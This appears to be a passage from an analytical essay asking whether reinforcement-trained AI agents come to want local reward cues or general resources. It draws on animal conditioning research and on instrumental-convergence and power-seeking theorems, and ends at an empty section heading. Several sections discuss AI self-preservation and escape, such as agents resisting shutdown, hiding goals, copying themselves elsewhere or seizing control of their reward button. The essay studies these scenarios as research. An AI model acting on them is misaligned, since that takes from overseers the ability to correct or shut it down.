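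Each narrow motive only has to correlate with reward in the situations where it operates, so a small bundle can be enough when developers use few kinds of scoring. The parts of the bundle don't have to be goals in the usual sense, and could be fixed habits such as closing every bracket.

However, Mallen doesn't expect training to push agents all the way to full reward. He suggests that an agent might mostly have the motives its developers intended, with weaker, stray motives accounting for the rest of its reward. In that case, scattered attachments would explain only a little of what the agent does.

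He defines a motive so broadly that any behaviour can count as the product of a bundle of motives, each aimed at the action the agent took. He considers this helpful because a single model can then cover both goals and fixed habits. But it also means that finding a bundle that fits an agent's past behaviour is no evidence for the view. Its defenders have to predict which attachments a given course of training will produce.

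### Proxies that are easy to read

Research on proxy failure offers one way to predict these attachments. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fearing plague paid people for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the money. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

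The officials wanted fewer rats but paid for something they could count. John and colleagues argue that nearly every system with a complex goal has to rely on a proxy like this, partly because the goal itself is hard to observe. They use "legibility" to mean how easily a regulator can observe and reward something. A proxy comes under pressure to fail when feedback depends on it and there are ways to produce it without serving the goal. They expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, but say this still needs rigorous testing.

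They also apply the idea to the brain, where rival representations of actions and cues compete for attention and time. Dopamine serves as a proxy for value and helps determine which representations win. An addictive drug raises dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens whatever led to taking the drug, whether or not it benefited the person. The representations are only patterns of activity, so this happens without any intent to cheat.

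In a published reply, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) extends the point about legibility. Ainslie argues that people can't directly observe abstract or distant goals, so they adopt proxies, and a proxy that makes a good story can become a goal in its own right. His examples include the belief that eating a certain food is morally good. He thinks such proxies win out because they are easy to grasp and stand out from their rivals, even when they predict nothing. However, his short commentary is about human imagination, and he reports no experiment to test the idea.

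If legibility decides what a learner becomes attached to, we should expect attachments to readable things over vague ones such as influence, but this gives no reason to expect attachments to local things over generally useful ones. An agent might well come to want green ticks, because a tick is easier to pick out than the quality of a program. But a bank balance or a count of remaining computing time is just as easy to read, and Skinner had already credited part of money's power to its definite form.

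### Would broad training wash out the cues?

Ngo and colleagues expect varied tasks to break many accidental links with reward. Turner saw a similar problem for his own view, since thoughts about reward could help an agent in every task, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, while only mazes would strengthen a motive specific to mazes. He replied that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do each rewarded activity.

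A better reply is that other tasks have little effect on a motive that is inactive during them. When the agent is planning deliveries, there is no green tick to pursue, so its desire for ticks does no harm and training does little to weaken it. To remove the attachment, developers would need programming tasks in which the tick sometimes appears after bad work, not just tasks in more subjects.

Some cues may also be present throughout training. If the same model grades answers in every subject and happens to give confident wording higher scores, the agent will tend to be rewarded for confident wording in every subject. Training on more subjects would then strengthen its attachment to confident wording. Another developer's agent, trained with a different grading model, might have no such attachment.

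The objection is stronger when training keeps introducing new kinds of task, since Mallen expects these to favour general motives. But he also accepts that early experience may prevent later learning. An agent that gets caught and penalised for a trick a few times may never try it again, so training can't correct this avoidance even if a subtler version of the trick would have earned more.

### Scattered motives in capable agents

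A motive as narrow as a desire for green ticks can still guide long and skilful plans, and Mallen thinks that some bundles of odd attachments would lead an agent to take over the world if it had the chance. Other attachments are probably harmless, such as a habit of closing brackets, which involves no planning.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes explains why developers might fail to stop such an agent. At present, if an agent does something unwanted, developers switch it off, change the reward or the training tasks, and try again. This worked well enough for agents like the one that collected points in a boat-racing game by going in circles. A much better planner would foresee the interruption and prepare for it, just as someone packs a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. It might hide its goals or copy itself to another computer,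 and by then it would be too late to correct its value function.

People do something similar to protect what they value. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change what their brains find rewarding. We approve because we share the aim of staying sober. A developer would not approve of an agent that altered its reward to protect an attachment to green ticks. Pope made the related point that Turner's rubbish-collecting agent might not desire button presses but would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the agent's values.

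## The view that odd goals still lead to the same means through planning

If agents can plan, the two readings of the lever experiment are compatible. Training could give each agent its own odd collection of final goals, as Turner and Byrnes expect, and capable agents could still pursue the same resources as means to those goals.

Omohundro made the basic argument in 2008 with a chess robot. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off unless its designers take great care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he explained that this is because a robot doesn't play chess while it is off. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he pointed out that the robot also needs computers to run on and could use money for chess books and tutors.

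Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. In discussing instrumental convergence, Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent feels. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

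Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine the two ideas in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to leave an AI with strange preferences that nobody chose, and they expect a sufficiently capable AI to take the world's resources to satisfy those preferences.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) came closest to proving that most goals lead to the same means. Its lead author, Alexander Turner, later helped to develop shard theory. The paper models the world as a set of states, with actions that take the agent from one state to another. A goal assigns a reward to every state, and an optimal agent follows whichever plan collects the most reward. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next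 step, and it becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by an average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here s is the agent's state, R is a goal, and V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best plan for R would collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

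Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. Let the reward of each state be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent at A can stay there or move to B, so it can get the larger of two random rewards. The larger is 2/3 on average, so this agent's power is 2/3.

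Now take a patient agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, and give the three places rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The room is the better choice in four of the six cases. The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A produces a goal that favours the room. Each goal that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours the room, so shutdown can never be the better choice for a majority of the reshuffled versions of a goal.

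A larger majority of goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown when staying on lets it reach more outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, gives a slightly larger example in which at least three-quarters of the reshuffled goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. They suggest that perhaps one goal in a million would have Pac-Man die immediately.

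This depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it has to enter the room through a doorway with its own reward. If it looks only one step ahead, it compares the doorway with shutdown, and a random goal is equally likely to rank either one higher.

Even for patient agents, the move that gives more power isn't always the best one. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can go straight to a place that leads to two possible endings, or to a place that leads to those two and a third. The second place gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But it is the better choice for only a third of random goals, those that favour the extra ending, and is a detour for the rest.

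The proofs cover agents that plan perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Power as a range of possible results

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that a goal consists of rewards collected step by step. His agents face a tree of choices that ends in various outcomes, which they can value in any way. An agent has more power at a given point in the tree when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes).

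If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger option. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because whatever the agent wants, it can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range this way, though he admits this takes quite a bit of idealisation. Survival also fits, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing.

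Real options are rarely that easy to compare, because each usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict the likelier choice between every pair of options unless we know something about the agent's goals. For example, an agent might face two options with the same four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees a good result instead of a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in a sense that holds for both agents.

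This matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly any goal, so Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by it unless they can already expect a very good result without it or would have to give up too much to try for it. He thinks the argument may be of relatively little use for prediction in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to that much power. So the argument applies mainly to systems far more capable than the people and machines around them.

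### What the critics dispute

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but isn't worth the time it would take. Gallow also proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is gathering resources.

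When an agent makes a series of choices, a bias towards keeping options open does appear. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and desires drawn at random from the same distribution, the first prize will be the favourite only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. This agrees with Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. If the safe option ends the game and Russian roulette offers further choices to those who live, random desires will tend to favour roulette. The example is somewhat contrived, since staying alive normally brings more choices.

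Gallow finds two other biases. Agents with random desires often do better to keep those desires, because an agent that changes them may later choose something it doesn't now want. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. The second bias Gallow finds is towards acts with predictable results. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over many good and bad outcomes, so the act is less often the best choice. Plans for gaining power tend to open up more choices but also to be less predictable, and Gallow, replying to readers of a draft, had no idea which bias would be stronger.

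In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad asks whether any of these arguments supports the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support the fear, an argument must show that many agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, whatever else they value.

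He thinks the informal argument fails because it relies on a weak sense of misalignment. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a goal its designers didn't intend, but it isn't dangerous. He also doubts that capable systems will misunderstand their goals as badly as the agent that hoarded keys. When he told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused. That shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, but not what it would do in the middle of a long task, just as sign-trackers go to the lever even though they know where the food arrives.

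Thorstad raises three objections to Turner's theorems. The first is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which does not by itself imply seizing resources on a catastrophic scale.

Next, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave. By the same kind of counting, most goals should now favour Dreamland, and developers could keep agents harmlessly occupied there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer infer much about what agents will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too. I see no easy way to avoid this problem for anyone who relies on the count alone, because the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

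His last objection is that an agent pursues its own goals, not reshuffled versions of them. Most reshufflings of a decent person's values would favour robbing, blackmailing or murdering an old lady over helping her across the street, but that doesn't make the person dangerous. The reshuffled goals matter only if training could easily have produced them.

Training doesn't pick goals at random, so even a correct theorem about random goals wouldn't be enough to predict what trained agents will do. However, the argument from planning requires only that gaining power helps achieve the goals that training actually produces, not most possible goals. Whether it does depends on what kind of goals they are.

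### One lever now or endless levers

Two agents could both want to touch levers and still have reason to act differently. The first wants to touch the lever in front of it once, right now. It has no use for money or a longer life, and gathering resources would only delay it. Gallow makes the same point about an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. The second agent has an equally odd goal, to touch as many levers as it can for as long as it can, and this gives it reason to build levers, protect them and stay switched on.

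Whether an odd goal leads to the same means depends partly on how much the agent discounts the future. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Suppose an agent that wants to touch levers can touch one a day, or can instead spend ten days building a machine that lets it touch two a day from then on. Building gives it 2γ^10 times as much discounted value as not building, where γ is the daily discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this ratio is about 0.7, so the agent should not build. With γ = 0.99 it is about 1.8, so the agent should build.

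This calculation assumes that a second lever is worth as much as the first. If one touch a day fully satisfies the agent, the machine is a waste of ten days, however patient the agent is. Wants that can be satisfied give less reason to seek power, but may still give some. An agent that wants to touch one lever next year has reason to make sure that it and the lever are both still there, and more power could always make that a little more certain. Whether the agent goes to extremes depends on what it would have to give up for the extra certainty and what else it cares about.

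The scope of the goal also matters. An agent that wants to touch levers itself can use only a limited number at a time, while one that wants levers everywhere could use any amount of metal.

Shard theory would suggest that a want can be active only in certain contexts, such as while a lever is in view. Such a want gives the agent no reason to prepare before the lever appears. It could still cause trouble if it stayed active long enough for the agent to make a plan, because one obvious plan is to keep the lever in view.

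An agent with many attachments may have some wants that are easy to satisfy and others that have no limit. The easy ones would often be satisfied, and a single unlimited want could then determine how the agent uses its remaining time and resources. But some of its other wants might rule out harmful means, as Thorstad's do in the bank case.

We can't tell from the standard lever experiment which kind of want a sign-tracker has. The nose-poking test suggests that the want can motivate at least a simple means of getting the lever, but the rat has no opportunity to secure more levers for the future.

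Evidence that learners come to want local cues therefore counts against only one of the two routes to power-seeking. If training reliably made agents want green ticks but never computing time for its own sake, Mill's and Skinner's explanation would not apply to them. But an agent that wanted endless ticks and could plan would still have a reason to get computing time. To cast doubt on the planned route, we would need evidence that the wants that training produces are brief, easily satisfied or inactive outside their usual setting, or that agents don't plan how to satisfy them.

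## When learning credits a shared resource and when it credits a local cue

Suppose an agent finishes a program with computing time to spare, a green tick appears, and then the agent earns reward. The spare computing time and the tick both came before the reward, so learning could attach value to either. The argument from many tasks suggests that learning will credit the computing time, while Byrnes's account suggests that it will credit the tick. Psychologists have studied the same problem in animals by presenting two cues together and then testing each alone.

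### Two cues at once

Leon Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967) showed that animals do not always learn about a cue that regularly comes just before something important, as psychologists had long assumed they would. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food in a dark chamber. Four times in each session, a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A score of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped altogether.

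One group had 16 trials with the noise and then eight with the noise and the light together. When Kamin tested the light alone, these rats scored 0.45, so they had learned almost nothing about it. Rats that had only the eight combined trials scored 0.05. Kamin called this blocking, because learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light. A group that had the same trials in the opposite order scored 0.25.

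The effect is hard to undo with more training. Kamin reports in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* that rats still scored 0.45 after 24 combined trials instead of eight. When the rats had only four noise trials at the start, blocking was partial and the score was 0.26.

The rats noticed the light. When Kamin first added it to the noise, 106 of 153 rats were less deterred from pressing than on the previous trial, and only 17 were more deterred. He concluded that an animal learns about a cue only when what follows surprises it, and these rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise. To test this, he made the shock four times as strong once he added the light. The rats then learned about the light and scored 0.14. A group that had the strong shock from the beginning scored 0.36, so the change in strength mattered more than the strength itself.

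*The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found that blocking also occurs with food in mice. However, a visual cue blocked another cue only after long training, even though the mice were already responding fully to the visual cue before then.

In overshadowing, which Pavlov had described in dogs, neither cue is trained beforehand. Kamin gave untrained rats eight trials with the light and a faint noise together. They learned about the light (a score of 0.03) but little about the noise (0.42), although other rats readily learned about the noise when they heard it alone. With a shock four times as strong, the rats learned about both.

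In 1968 Allan Wagner and colleagues reported a third effect, relative validity. A light always came on with one of two tones, and reward followed half of the trials. For some rats, reward followed every trial with one tone and none with the other. For the rest, reward followed each tone half the time. The light predicted reward equally well for all the rats, but those that could rely on the tones learned much less about the light. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, count this finding and Kamin's among the challenges to the old assumption that pairing is enough for learning.

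### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned Kamin's idea of surprise into a formula. As Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, set it out, the value of a cue changes on each trial by

ΔV = α · β · (λ − V_total)

Here α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. λ is the most value the reward can support, and V_total is the summed value of all the cues present. The term in brackets measures surprise. Earlier theories compared λ with the value of each cue separately, so they didn't explain why one cue would affect learning about another.

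Blocking follows because V_total is already close to λ after many trials with the noise, so the light can gain almost no value. A stronger shock raises λ, which leaves room for the light to gain value.

In overshadowing, each cue's value starts at zero and grows in proportion to the cue's salience until the values add up to λ. If the light is four times as salient as the noise, it ends with four-fifths of the total. By this rule, a stronger shock raises λ but should not change the shares. The noise's small share may then be enough to stop a rat from pressing, which would explain why overshadowing seemed to vanish in Kamin's experiment.

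Explaining relative validity requires the extra assumption that values change faster on rewarded trials than on unrewarded ones. Suppose the light and both tones are equally salient and a full reward is worth 1. With equal learning rates, the light would end with a value of 1/3 for both groups of rats. If the learning rate is twice as high on rewarded trials, the light ends at 0.44 when the tones are uninformative and at 0.33 when they are informative. Wagner and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

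The rule also applies to some machines. Siegel and Allan note that it is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a standard way of adjusting the weights in a simple network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs.

### Many tasks with one resource in common

In this invented example, an agent learns K tasks, each with its own local cue, such as the green tick in programming. One resource is present in all the tasks. Every success brings a reward of 1, with both the resource and the task's local cue present. Each local cue is s times as salient as the resource. All values start at zero and change in small steps as the agent learns.

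Let R be the value of the resource and L the value of the local cue in the current task. After each success they change by

ΔR = a · (1 − R − L)

ΔL = s · a · (1 − R − L)

where a is a small constant. Whenever a local cue gains value, the resource gains 1/s as much. The resource gains in every task, so its value always equals the sum of all the local cues' values divided by s. Learning stops when the reward no longer surprises the agent in any task, which means that R + L = 1 in each. Every local cue then has the value 1 − R, and therefore

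R = K · (1 − R)/s, which gives R = K/(K + s)

| Tasks (K) | Salience of local cues (s) | Value of the resource | Value of each local cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

So the resource gets more than half the value when the number of tasks, K, is greater than the salience ratio, s. Either view can be right, depending on K and s. With a single task and a conspicuous cue, as in the lever experiment, the local cue gets nearly all the value.

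However, K counts different local cues, and there may be far fewer cues than tasks. If the same green tick appears in all ten tasks, it gains value in every one, just as the resource does. The resource then gets only 1/(1 + s) of the value, however many tasks the developer adds. Mallen describes this situation, in which a few scoring methods cover every subject.

The order of training also matters. If the agent finishes each task before starting the next and never returns to earlier ones, the resource already has some value when each new task begins, which partly blocks learning about the new cue. With K = 10 and s = 20, the resource then ends at 0.39 instead of 0.33. If the resource had reached its full value of 1 before the first task, no local cue would gain any value.

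### When the resource and the cue come apart

In the example, the resource and the local cue always appear together before reward, so the agent cannot learn which one matters. That is the only reason salience and the number of tasks determine which one gets credit. Once training includes cases where one appears without the other, the long-run values depend on those cases instead.

If the resource sometimes appears alone and no reward follows, its value must fall to 0 for the agent to predict these cases correctly. The local cues then end up with all the value, whatever K and s are. This is a serious problem for the view that agents come to want general means for their own sake, because an agent usually has computing time for long stretches in which it earns nothing, while the tick appears only when the agent succeeds.

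The food cup in the lever experiment has the same disadvantage, because it stays in the chamber between trials, when no food comes, while the lever appears only just before food. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, modelled this by having the cup lose value whenever the rat visits it between trials and finds nothing. The model implies that rats given more time to visit the empty cup should turn more to the lever. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, tested this by lengthening the pause between trials, and both sign-tracking and the dopamine response to the lever increased. A longer pause also makes the lever a more informative sign that food is near, so the cup's loss of value may not be the whole explanation.

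The resource can keep some value if another cue signals failure. Suppose a red cross specific to the task appears after every failed attempt. The cross can then acquire a negative value that cancels the resource's positive one. With ten tasks and equally salient cues, the resource ends at 0.48, each tick at 0.52 and each cross at −0.48. Kamin saw something similar when he taught rats that a noise meant shock and then repeatedly presented the noise with a light and no shock. By the eighth such trial, the rats had almost stopped reacting to the combination (a score of 0.41), but they reacted more strongly when the noise next came on alone (0.17), because the light had partly protected the noise from losing its association with shock.

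If the local cues sometimes appear without the resource and no reward follows, their value falls to 0 and the resource gains all the value, again whatever K and s are. The same happens if success is sometimes rewarded when the resource is present but no local cue is. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* illustrates this with a light that comes before food, sometimes alone and sometimes with a tone. When the two kinds of trial are mixed at random, the tone gains some value at first, but the light, which is more frequent, eventually predicts the food by itself.

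In the example, doing this in one task is enough. If, in programming, the tick sometimes appears without the resource and no reward follows, the tick's value has to fall to 0 and the resource's to rise to 1. The resource then predicts the full reward in every other task as well, so the local cues there also lose their value. Like the argument from many tasks, this assumes that the agent recognises the resource as the same thing everywhere. Otherwise it would learn each task separately, as if K were 1.

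Real resources are often useful only in combination with something else, such as a working program. If the resource and the local cue bring reward together but not alone, the rule cannot represent this, because it only adds their values. In a single task where the resource alone, the local cue alone, and both together are equally common, each cue's value settles at 1/3 of the reward, so the agent expects only 2/3 of the reward when both are present. A network with intermediate layers can learn to detect the combination and credit that instead. We therefore need experiments on trained networks, such as the maze-agent experiments discussed later, to find out how they assign credit in practice.

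### The effect of delay

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment, but an agent may get a resource early in a task and see the tick only at the end. Temporal-difference learning extends the same idea to a sequence of moments. It compares the estimated value of each moment with the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the following moment, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. This spreads value backwards from the reward, as in Byrnes's account.

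If each step back from the reward multiplies the value by 0.9, an event one step before the reward is worth 0.9 of it, and an event 20 steps before is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An agent that collects computing time early in a long task would therefore value doing so much less than making the tick appear just before the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two values are 0.99 and 0.82, so the difference is much smaller.

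An early event can gain value by leading to a later one, so the two don't have to share a fixed amount of value as competing cues do. But a resource that is still in view when the tick appears also has to compete with the tick for value.

Delay does not always favour local cues. The form of REINFORCE given earlier gives an action at the start of an attempt the same weight as one at the end. It may need more attempts to distinguish useful early actions from useless ones, because many later events can also affect the result, but it does not systematically undervalue early actions.

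### From predicting reward to being wanted

So far "value" has meant what a cue contributes to the expectation of reward. A cue can have this kind of value without being wanted. In the review *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) separates an agent's beliefs about what leads to what from its reward function, which assigns a worth to each outcome. Rigoli then examines whether and when learning can give a cue a worth of its own, so that the agent wants the cue itself.

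An animal that works for a food cue might still be hoping for food. To rule this out, John Parkinson and colleagues (2005) first paired a cue with sugar water, then used a drug that causes sickness to put the rats off the sugar water, as Morrison and colleagues did. The rats still pressed a lever to make the cue appear. Rigoli takes this as evidence that the cue had become a goal in itself. The explanation is that conditioning gives the cue a stored value, which the animal uses as a reward when it plans. Planning and learned wanting can therefore work together, since a rat may use everything it knows to get something that learning has made attractive.

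Rigoli adds that long training makes ordinary actions less sensitive to a spoiled reward, and that nobody has tested whether this also happens when animals work to get a cue. An animal that repeatedly gets the cue without the reward gradually stops working for the cue, although research on other conditioned responses suggests that the acquired want might return in a new setting.

Wanting a cue may depend less on the reward when the cue is further removed from it. Rigoli recounts an experiment in which Rescorla first paired a light with food and then paired a tone with the light, without giving any food. After he made the food less valuable, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. If resources behave like the tone, an agent might value them less than a cue close to the reward, but continue to value them after the reward loses its appeal. Nobody has yet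 checked whether animals would also work to produce such a tone.

Rigoli also suggests why evolution might have favoured animals that turn means into ends. Planning every choice back to food or safety would take too much computation. If money leads to good things in most situations, simply seeking money takes far less. This supports Mill and Skinner, because the shortcut works best for means that are useful almost everywhere. Rigoli proposed in earlier work that a cue becomes more valuable when it predicts reward in many contexts, which is consistent with the K/(K + s) result. But the review says that this still needs systematic testing, and it finds at best modest support for Skinner's version, in which a cue gains value from being tied to several kinds of reward.

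It is harder to explain how an agent could come to want resources in general. Rigoli points out that research on conditioned reinforcement deals with concrete things such as lights and sounds. A person who has learned to value attending services and wearing traditional clothes might infer that they value respect for tradition, and then pursue that in new situations. Rigoli calls this idea speculative. An agent would need to make a similar inference to go from wanting computing time and money to wanting resources in general.

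The example kept salience, s, constant, but salience can also change with experience. Pearce and Bouton report that animals are slower to learn about a cue they have often met with no consequence. This would slow learning about a resource that is always in the background. Nicholas Mackintosh, however, proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted reward well. Consistent with this, animals that have learned to use colour and ignore orientation tend to learn a new problem faster if colour matters there too. A learner like this might attend more and more to a resource that had proved useful, but Pearce and Bouton judge the experiments on Mackintosh's idea contradictory overall.

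The biggest difficulty in applying the Rescorla-Wagner rule to wants is that two animals can predict reward equally well but want different things. Lesaint and colleagues reproduce this difference in a model that combines a planning system, which favours going straight to the food cup, with a system that stores separate values for the lever and the cup. Shifting the balance between the two systems turns a simulated goal-tracker, which approaches the cup, into a sign-tracker, which approaches the lever. When they replaced the second system with one that stores values only for whole situations, the new system also favoured going straight to the cup, and no sign-trackers appeared. So whether a learner comes to want a lever may depend on whether it represents the lever as a separate thing, which is an assumption built into the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

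Direct evidence also suggests that wanting may escape the competition between cues. In *Effects of predictive and incentive value manipulation on sign- and goal-tracking behavior*, María-Ríos, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2023) found that a competing cue could block goal-tracking, while sign-tracking resisted blocking. They also found that spoiling the reward reduced sign-tracking but not goal-tracking, the reverse of what Morrison and colleagues reported, so it is too early to rely on either result. But if sign-tracking does resist blocking, an agent could also come to want the green tick even when a resource already predicts reward perfectly.

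## What sign-tracking experiments show animals come to want

If wanting is partly independent of the competition between cues, we can't use the Rescorla-Wagner rule to predict which cues an animal will come to want. We need experiments to find out, and the simplest kind keeps the food the same and changes the cue.

### A lever and a tone for the same pellet

In *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum*, Ahrens, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) gave each rat 20 trials a session with a lever and 20 with a tone, in mixed order. Each cue lasted eight seconds, and the same kind of banana pellet followed both. Twelve of the rats were sign-trackers, but they too went to the food cup when the tone sounded. Within days they did this as reliably as they approached the lever, so they had evidently learned that the tone predicted food.

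The researchers also recorded 424 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that responds to how attractive a reward cue is. In sign-trackers, the lever produced strong changes in firing that lasted as long as it was extended, but the tone did not. In goal-trackers, the neurons responded similarly to both cues.

In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross (2019) used a stock of rats in which more than 95% become sign-trackers when the cue is a lever. They trained half the rats with a lever as the cue and half with a series of clicks, and the rats trained with clicks went to the food cup. Drugs that block the D1 family of dopamine receptors impaired learning with either cue, while drugs that block the D2 family impaired only the approach to the lever. Roughley and Killcross suggest that the D1 family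 helps animals learn what a cue predicts, and that the D2 family may help make the cue attractive.

Rats notice the tone and learn from it, so low salience alone can't explain its weakness. In earlier work cited by Meyer and colleagues, rats that could locate a sound still didn't readily approach it, so trouble locating the tone can't be the whole explanation either. Unlike a tone, a lever moves, and a rat can grasp and chew it. A small light seems closer to a lever than to a tone, since sign-trackers work harder than goal-trackers for a light that has come before food or cocaine.

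So predicting what a rat will want requires knowing the form of the cue as well as the reward. That form has nothing to do with how much food the cue brings or how many purposes it serves.

### Working for a sound

Approach is a poor measure of wanting when a rat can't gnaw the cue, so Meyer and colleagues also tested whether rats would work for a tone. They first trained 47 rats with the lever and classified 29 as sign-trackers, 7 as goal-trackers and 11 as in between. The rats then spent five days learning that a tone came before the pellet. All of them went to the cup when the tone sounded, and a rat's earlier preference for the lever did not predict how often it did so (correlation −0.06).

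In the final nose-poke test, the rats used the hole that played the tone more than the one that did nothing, and sign-trackers and goal-trackers worked equally hard for the tone. So a rat can want a cue it never approaches, and experiments that record only approach will miss some of what animals want.

Still, the tone was the weaker cue. In another experiment, the lever and the tone came on together before each pellet. The rats later worked for either one alone, but harder for the lever, and sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers only for the lever. The researchers always tested the tone first, which may explain part of the difference.

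Timing also mattered. Meyer and colleagues played other rats two sounds in a row, one starting eight seconds before the pellet and the other four seconds before. Both sounds came before every pellet, but the rats worked harder for the later one, as temporal-difference learning would predict.

### Places as cues

Animals can become attached to a whole place. A rat that once drank beer in a particular chamber will look for beer again when it returns. Haight and Flagel (2014), in *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus…*, mention early evidence that goal-trackers may be more prone than sign-trackers to this attachment, especially where drugs are involved. Heck and colleagues report similar findings in their 2026 review and add that most of the differences between the two types disappear after rats have had cocaine on and off for a while.

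Goal-trackers may therefore be less indifferent to cues than they appear in the lever test. They may be inclined to want something other than the lever.

A chamber is larger than a lever but no more useful. The rat's interest in the chamber where it drank beer depends on its particular history, just as the sign-tracker's interest in the lever does.

### When the cue costs food

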